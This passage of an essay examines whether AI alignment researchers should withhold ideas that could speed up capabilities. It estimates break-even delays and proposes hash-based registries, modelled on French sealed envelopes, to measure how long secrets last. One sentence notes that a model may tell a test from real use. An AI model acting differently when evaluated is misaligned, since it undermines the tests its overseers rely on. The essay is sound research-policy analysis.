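The team had kept quiet because Soares's way of thinking might be useful for capabilities as well as alignment. If they discussed it with other alignment researchers, it could spread through that community and reach OpenAI. Kwa later guessed that there was a 15% chance that the mindset was useful for capabilities. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people without publishing. The chance that it was both useful for capabilities and would spread was therefore about 2%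 with care and 7.5% without. Earlier in the project, he would have put the chance that it was useful for capabilities at 45%, which would triple both figures.

Kwa warned that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. He now thinks the team had too little evidence to justify its caution and should have shared more. A breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team could have worked openly until it had impressive results and then kept its work private.

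Soares replied that he had only thought it possible that some of his ideas could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it, which is very different from being confident that any particular idea works. He added that most don't. He also said that the team owed its confidentiality to one of its members, Vivek Hebbar, and to Hebbar's judgement, not to him, and that he had tried to explain this to everyone, perhaps without success. Kwa then corrected his own account. Soares had demanded silence in only a couple of cases, but the team had preferred to ask him anyway, so they seem to have kept more secret than the rules required.

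Other team members gave Bird Concept and colleagues different accounts. Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those six months than ever before, but he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett placed his own view between Gillen's and Kwa's. All three mentioned trouble communicating with Soares, which Gillen thought had made the project take about twice as long. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience. Soares recalled that he had been reluctant from the start to give the project much of his time. Secrecy was one problem among several, and the late criticism is the clearest harm that Kwa traces to it.

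Even an open project might have struggled to get outside criticism. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Secrecy gives those academics another reason to ignore the field.

### What newcomers and colleagues can't learn

Nobody knows in advance who will have the next useful idea. Beren points out that if only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to read new machine-learning research, almost everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and he could not have done it if physicists had circulated their papers only among professors at a few elite universities.

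A milder version of this has happened in research on preventing engineered pandemics. Senior researchers are careful about what they discuss, so newcomers focus on the few projects that everyone seems to consider safe. One researcher grew tired of being asked repeatedly whether they would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light.

Secrecy can also keep colleagues from knowing about one another's work. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by a researcher who was at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes a rule against asking colleagues what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. Staff were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. That prevents duplicated work only if the executive understands every project well enough to notice the overlap.

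Some readers thought the rule was reasonable for an organisation with real secrets to protect. A critic answered that the rule hid only who was working on a secret project, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build an AI system.

Conjecture defended secrecy but acknowledged its general drawback. It wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food" and not solutions, and that all the value of these ideas comes from sharing them.

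### Debates in which nobody describes the machine

Seth Herd complains that alignment researchers avoid describing how powerful AI might work. His complaint applies especially to arguments about strategy, because how soon such AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align both depend on how it works. If the researchers who understand this best say little, less informed researchers may dominate the debate.

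In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Herd describes one debate that has stalled. Language models seem to understand human values rather well, which might mean alignment will be easier than people feared. But powerful AI may be very different from a language model, in which case most of the difficulties remain. Someone who expects a different design would have to describe it to explain why alignment would still be hard. Herd knows of no discussion that gets much further before trailing off "into minutia and generalities".

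Herd offers secrecy only as a possible explanation, and these debates might also stall because nobody has a good model.

### Subjects that researchers avoid

Some researchers avoid any work that could also advance AI capabilities. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, a 2023 post by a forum user called 307th, argues that this makes alignment research worse. According to the post, working out how to build an aligned general intelligence requires learning something about how to build a general intelligence. The most promising alignment work will therefore tend to have uses for capabilities, and researchers who avoid all such work will miss the directions most likely to succeed.

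The post gives the example of interpretability, where two researchers at Convergence Analysis advised people to consider safer topics first. It also argues that secrecy keeps alignment research from the people building the most advanced systems, who would have to use it.

Steven Byrnes disliked the post's tone and thought the post exaggerated, but he agreed that the downsides of secrecy were real. He thinks researchers should weigh them against the benefits case by case. He also pointed out that the ideas MIRI keeps private may not be alignment research, in which case safety research loses less than the post assumes.

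307th says the trade is a bad one on almost any view of how much delay is worth. That is hard to accept, because 307th also doubts that alignment will be very hard and approves of the leading AI companies. Someone as pessimistic as Leake would tolerate much more harm to safety research for the same delay.

Secrecy probably harms tools the most, because they improve as people use them. In a discussion of whether interpretability research should stay private, one commenter compared it to open-source software, which thousands of people have improved by reporting problems and making small fixes. The commenter would rather everyone could look inside their models in five years' time, even if capabilities were six months further ahead as a result.

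### Sharing without publishing

Soares accepts that secrecy slows research and has proposed a way to reduce the delay. Interpretability researchers from different organisations would promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities, and would then share freely with one another. He thinks interpretability is not yet close to insights that would help capabilities much, and that making it private now would stop the field from growing. But if the research goes well enough to matter, he expects it to produce serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe, and thinks it would then have to become private.

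*a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* favours a single organisation for the best researchers, "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and criticises MIRI for not filling that role. By Kwa's account, his project was partly closed on the inside too.

As a closed network grows, its members get more criticism of their ideas, but leaks also become more likely. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a given idea within a year, the chance that it leaks is about 5% for a group of five and about 40% for a network of 50. Beren adds that the trusted members would soon have too many requests to judge, and that most of the insights needed for alignment will probably come from people outside the group.

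He may put too little weight on rare but important ideas. In a comment on *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, a forum post that shares his essay, one reader argues that a few ideas, such as quantum mechanics and Shannon's information theory, account for much of scientific progress. If so, a habit of caution that caught one idea that important could be worthwhile despite many false alarms.

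Byrnes's method doesn't require a network. He reasons that if an idea about AI is important and true, people will discover it on the way to building powerful AI. So he can keep an idea to himself, perhaps continue thinking about it, and work on other problems until someone else publishes it. Then he can openly do the alignment research that depends on it. If the idea is wrong, he hasn't wasted anyone else's time.

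Secrecy does little harm to safety research if others publish the idea within a few months, but then it doesn't delay capabilities much either. If they take five years, the alignment work that depends on the idea may start five years late, except for whatever Byrnes can do alone. And if a company finds the idea and uses it without ever publishing it, he could wait indefinitely for it to become public. He calls decisions about whether to publish "super annoying and stressful" and doesn't expect ever to know whether he has chosen correctly.

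### Is it different for information about what models can do?

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano guesses that the benefits of sharing certain information about AI agents are five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. This information includes tests for agents, the results of those tests, and descriptions of what the agents do well and badly. It can also include small improvements in how to build an agent, where these are hard to separate from the results.

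He argues that a developer who underestimates a model may take too few precautions. For example, the developer may not realise that the model can tell a test from real use. Governments also react to what AI systems can do. Researchers at AI companies already have a good sense of these capabilities from working with the models, so publishing them mostly informs people outside the field.

He calls the ratio a wild guess. He also wrote the post at the request of a team that runs such tests. He had helped set up that team, although he says he supported it because he already believed in the work. Soares would presumably disagree with him in some cases, since a test result can be an existence proof.

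The ratio doesn't apply to a new training method, because publishing one helps people build stronger models, but a government learns little from it about what those models can do.

### How much lost work cancels a delay?

Suppose a dangerous level of AI is T days away, and secrecy delays it by D days but slows safety research by a fraction s. Researchers then do (T + D) × (1 − s) days' worth of work before it arrives, compared with T if they share freely. The two are equal when:

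D = s × T / (1 − s)

The table gives the delay that secrecy must produce to break even:

| Slowdown in safety research | AI level two years away | AI level five years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 days | 18 days |
| 5% | 38 days | 3 months |
| 10% | 81 days | 7 months |
| 50% | 2 years | 5 years |

The 50% row uses the illustrative figure from Leake's critic for what would happen if alignment researchers stopped publishing.

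Under the generous assumptions of an earlier calculation, safety researchers could delay AI by about six days for each year in which they withheld 50 ideas, or 12 days over two years. That gain disappears if the field loses 12 days' worth of work to secrecy over those two years, which is 1.6% of the total, or about eight minutes of an eight-hour day. A researcher who spends two hours working out whether an idea is safe to mention uses up three weeks of that allowance.

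Keeping a single exceptional idea secret can easily pass this test. Withholding the overlooked idea with a multiplier of ten, which gave a delay of 5.4 months, would be worthwhile unless doing so slowed all safety research by at least 18%.

The calculation is different for one confidential project, because the whole field benefits from a delay while the team bears most of the burden. Kwa later estimated that his team's caution lowered the chance of a dangerous spread by about five percentage points. If such a spread would have brought powerful AI a month closer, the caution delayed powerful AI by about 1.6 days on average. For a field of 300 alignment researchers, that adds up to about 470 days of one person's work. A team of six would cancel that gain if it spent an extra 11 weeks on work that an outsider could have told them to drop. In a field of 1,000 researchers, canceling it would take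 almost nine months of such work.

In these figures, everyone's work is interchangeable, but Soares thinks alignment depends on work that has to be done in sequence. If others have to wait for a confidential project to finish, two days of avoidable confusion would cancel the 1.6 days, however many other researchers there are.

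## How could anyone measure whether withholding works?

Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends largely on how long withheld ideas stay hidden, and nobody has measured this for the safety community. The known cases are a poor sample, because people usually learn that an idea was withheld only after someone else publishes it. Better evidence would require researchers to record their ideas before others find them.

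### Why the known cases mislead

Suppose safety researchers withhold a batch of ideas, and others take five years on average to find each one. After two years, others have found about a third of them. The average wait for that third is only 11 months, because it excludes every idea that takes longer than two years to find. If others took six months on average instead, the average wait for ideas found within two years would be about five and a half months. Counting only the ideas already found would therefore make a tenfold difference in average wait look twofold.

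Studies of software flaws had the same problem. In Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*, Lillian Ablon described her RAND study as the first that didn't rely on invented data or on flaws people had already discovered.

Claims made in hindsight are unreliable too, partly because vague ideas match many papers. If a description is loose enough to fit one unrelated paper in 10,000, and the field publishes 5,000 papers a month, the first false match will turn up after about two months.

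A leak can also look like a rediscovery. A researcher mentions an idea over dinner, it reaches someone else through a friend of a friend, and a year later that person publishes a paper on it, perhaps without knowing where the idea came from.

Even a perfect record of the wait leaves out what would have happened if the researcher had published. In principle, a researcher could study this by tossing a coin for each idea, publishing it either at once or six months later, and comparing how soon other people used the ideas in each group. But people who withhold ideas think publication is dangerous, so few would agree to this. The experiment would also measure when people adopt an idea, not when powerful AI arrives. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect a delay of a day or two.

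### Recording an idea without revealing it

A researcher can prove they had an idea by a certain date by publishing a cryptographic hash of a written description of it. A hash function turns a text into a short string of letters and digits. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find another text that gives the same string. Once someone else publishes the idea, the researcher releases the original text, and anyone can check that it gives the hash published earlier.

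A short text is less safe, because an outsider could hash likely wordings until one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing it prevents this.

In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs for software flaws that one of the company's models had found (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). They could not yet safely release the documents themselves, but promised to release each one within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw. They also warned that a hash proves nothing about what a file contains, and that the files could be empty.

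To measure how long others take to find a withheld idea, a researcher would need to record in advance the idea, the papers and conversations that prompted it, and what would count as someone else finding it. The researcher should also list everyone they tell, as Conjecture's policy requires for secret projects, to help distinguish leaks from independent discoveries.

Every few months, judges would compare the text with published papers. They shouldn't know when the researcher wrote the text or when the papers came out, and some of the papers should be older than the text. A match with an older paper means the idea was already public, so the researcher had nothing to withhold. The registry can't match ideas by their hashes, because descriptions of the same idea in different words produce unrelated hashes.

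No public registry of this kind seems to exist for AI capability ideas, and no safety researcher seems to have published a personal log. The method appeared in the community as early as January 2011, when a user of LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, posted the hash of a prediction.

The closest proposal, from *niplav's shortform*, is a registry to which researchers would send the hash of a dangerous idea. They could collect a reward once someone else had published the idea. The reward would be larger for more dangerous ideas and longer waits. It would shrink as more people found the idea, giving finders a reason not to share it. The proposal came out of about six hours of thought and discussion, and niplav acknowledges that rewards might encourage people to look for dangerous ideas. Unlike published papers, such a registry could show that three people had found the same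 idea when none of them had published it, provided they each registered it separately and later revealed it.

In *Sealed Predictions*, George describes a working web app that seals claims until a chosen date. Users can't delete a claim, so they can't make many guesses and keep only the ones that come true. A serious drawback for capability ideas is that the app sends every claim to an OpenAI moderation service before encrypting it. George could also decrypt claims early.

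### Sealed envelopes in France

The French Academy of Sciences has run a paper version of such a registry since 1735. Its current rules, the *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), give the purpose as fixing the date of a discovery without publishing it. According to the magazine Pour la Science (2013), people deposited more than 18,000 sealed envelopes between 1735 and 2012. Few depositors asked the Academy to open theirs, but since 1976 a commission has opened envelopes that are at least 100 years old.

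Most of the ideas led to nothing useful. Many of the envelopes on making organic chemicals contained a basic error, and others described a method that worked but was out of date. A few described a sound method that someone else discovered just after the deposit.

It can be hard to say when a wait ended. In one envelope, from February 1901, Charles Bertolus proposed replacing the carbon filaments in light bulbs with metals such as tungsten. The Hungarian company Tungsram patented a tungsten lamp in 1903. But tungsten is brittle, and Bertolus hadn't explained how to make a thin filament from it. Mass production began only after 1910, when an engineer at General Electric worked out how to stretch the metal. The wait was about two years if the idea was to use tungsten, and at least nine if it was a bulb that could be mass-produced. Publishing in 1901 might not have brought the mass-produced bulb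 any sooner, because Bertolus hadn't solved the filament problem.

The date on a sealed envelope doesn't prove that the author worked independently, so a researcher should also record what they had read. On 20 July 1869 Louis Pasteur read an Austrian report on a silkworm disease, and six days later he deposited an envelope disputing its conclusions.

### What counts as the same idea?

Software researchers have developed stricter rules for matching. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three AI models could find six known flaws. An attempt counted only if it identified the flaw's location and cause, how an attacker could trigger it, and what harm could plausibly follow. The models reported 53 candidate flaws in 54 attempts, but only six attempts passed. People judged the results because keyword matching couldn't reliably tell the right flaw from a different one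 in the same file.

A similar rule for AI ideas could require a paper to report the same change to a model, made for the same reason, with a gain of about the size the researcher predicted.

Human judges would have to read the idea, which increases the risk of a leak. *HoF-Bench* (2026), another test of rediscovery, used an automated judge that wasn't shown which system had produced each report. A researcher could run an open-weight model as the judge on their own computer so that nobody else saw the idea. They would need to compare its decisions with those of human judges on ideas that are already public.

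Software makers can also see some finds that never become public, because people report flaws to them privately. *MobileCybench* (2026) describes 23 flaws that were missing from the public record, and the software's maintainers confirmed 12 of them. The paper doesn't claim that any of the 12 was a first discovery, since a maintainer may already have had a private report. AI has no equivalent of the maintainer, so if a company finds a registered idea and keeps it secret, the registry will still count the idea as not found by anyone else.

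### Estimating the wait

Imagine that researchers registered 20 ideas a little over 11 months ago, and that others have since found 12 of them:

| | Ideas | Total months hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Found by others | 12 | 60 |
| Not yet found | 8 | 90 |
| All | 20 | 150 |

The 12 ideas that others found stayed hidden for five months on average. That average is too low for all 20 ideas because it leaves out the eight that are still hidden. Nobody knows how long those eight will stay hidden, but each has already lasted 11 months, and an estimate for all 20 should include those months.

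If the chance of a find is the same every month, at a rate λ, the probability of an idea being found at time t is proportional to λ × e^(−λt). The probability that it is still hidden at time t is e^(−λt). Multiplying these together for all 20 ideas gives:

λ^12 × e^(−150λ)

This is largest when λ = 12/150 = 0.08, so the best estimate is 0.08 finds a month, or a mean wait of 1/0.08 = 12.5 months.

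With only 12 finds, luck matters a lot. The 95% interval for a count of 12 is about 6.2 to 21 expected finds. Dividing 150 idea-months by each gives a mean wait of between about 7 and 24 months. That range is wide, but it would count against both a mean of six months and one of five years. With 100 finds at the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 10 and 15 months. If there were no finds in 150 idea-months, the mean wait would probably be more than 50 months.

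If three of the 12 finds were really leaks, the rate of independent discovery would be 9/150 per month, and the mean wait for an independent discovery would be 16.7 months. The original 12.5 months would still be the right estimate of how long the secrets last, because a leak also ends a secret.

This calculation can go wrong if some ideas are much harder to find than others. In *HoF-Bench*, when the models had extra context, every model found 21 of the flaws and none found another 11. In the earlier mixture, nine in ten ideas are found after four months on average and the rest after 60. The true mean is 9.6 months, but a registry that followed 20 such ideas for 11 months would typically estimate about five. The registry would need to run for years and calculate the rate separately for newer and older ideas.

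Ablon and Bogart's RAND study used 14 years of data on 127 attack programs that relied on secret flaws, including flaws that nobody else was known to have found. They assumed that the flaws still hidden at the end would last about as long as similar ones that others had already found. A constant rate of discovery fitted the data fairly well. With an average life of 6.9 years, that rate predicts that others will find a quarter of the flaws within 2 years and three-quarters within 9.6 years. The actual figures were 1.5 and 9.5 years.

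Their records also show how a secret's owner can distort the data. The group that held the flaws had disclosed eight of them itself, sometimes because it realised someone else was about to find them. A safety researcher might likewise publish an idea to get credit before someone else finds it. If the registry then treated the idea as withdrawn, it would miss a find that was only weeks away and overestimate how long others take to find such ideas.

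### What a registry would miss

An idea that doesn't work may never be found by anyone else, and every month it stays in the registry makes secrecy look more effective. If six of the eight unfound ideas in the example don't work, removing them leaves 82.5 idea-months and cuts the mean wait from 12.5 months to about seven. But nobody would know which ones to remove without testing them.

A match doesn't prove that an idea works either. In 1903 and 1904 the French physicist René Blondlot deposited envelopes ahead of four of his papers on N-rays, a new kind of radiation that turned out not to exist. Researchers published more than 300 articles about the rays within three years.

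The people who register ideas may also be unrepresentative of those who have them. An archivist told The Connexion (*France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*) that the Academy still receives about 50 envelopes a year, almost all from people outside universities and research institutes. An AI registry might likewise attract outsiders who want recognition, while company employees with tested ideas might stay away because of their contracts.

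Estimates of the average life of software flaws differ widely depending on whose flaws they cover. RAND's estimate was 6.9 years, while Brown, of the security company Exodus, put it at about one year in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that RAND's collection was small and perhaps unusual.

A registry could also help rivals. George's app displays a public teaser for each sealed claim, which would show them where to look. Even bare hashes reveal something if a well-known researcher registers five in the week after a new model comes out. Researchers could hide these bursts by publishing one hash every week, hashing random text in weeks when they have nothing to register, as long as they later reveal which hashes were dummies.

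Researchers could reduce the risk of leaks by never handing over their ideas. For the estimate, each researcher would only need to report how many of their ideas others had found and the total months of waiting. A group could add up these numbers every year and open only the records of ideas that others had already published. Outsiders would still have to take the researchers' word that the remaining hashes stood for real ideas.
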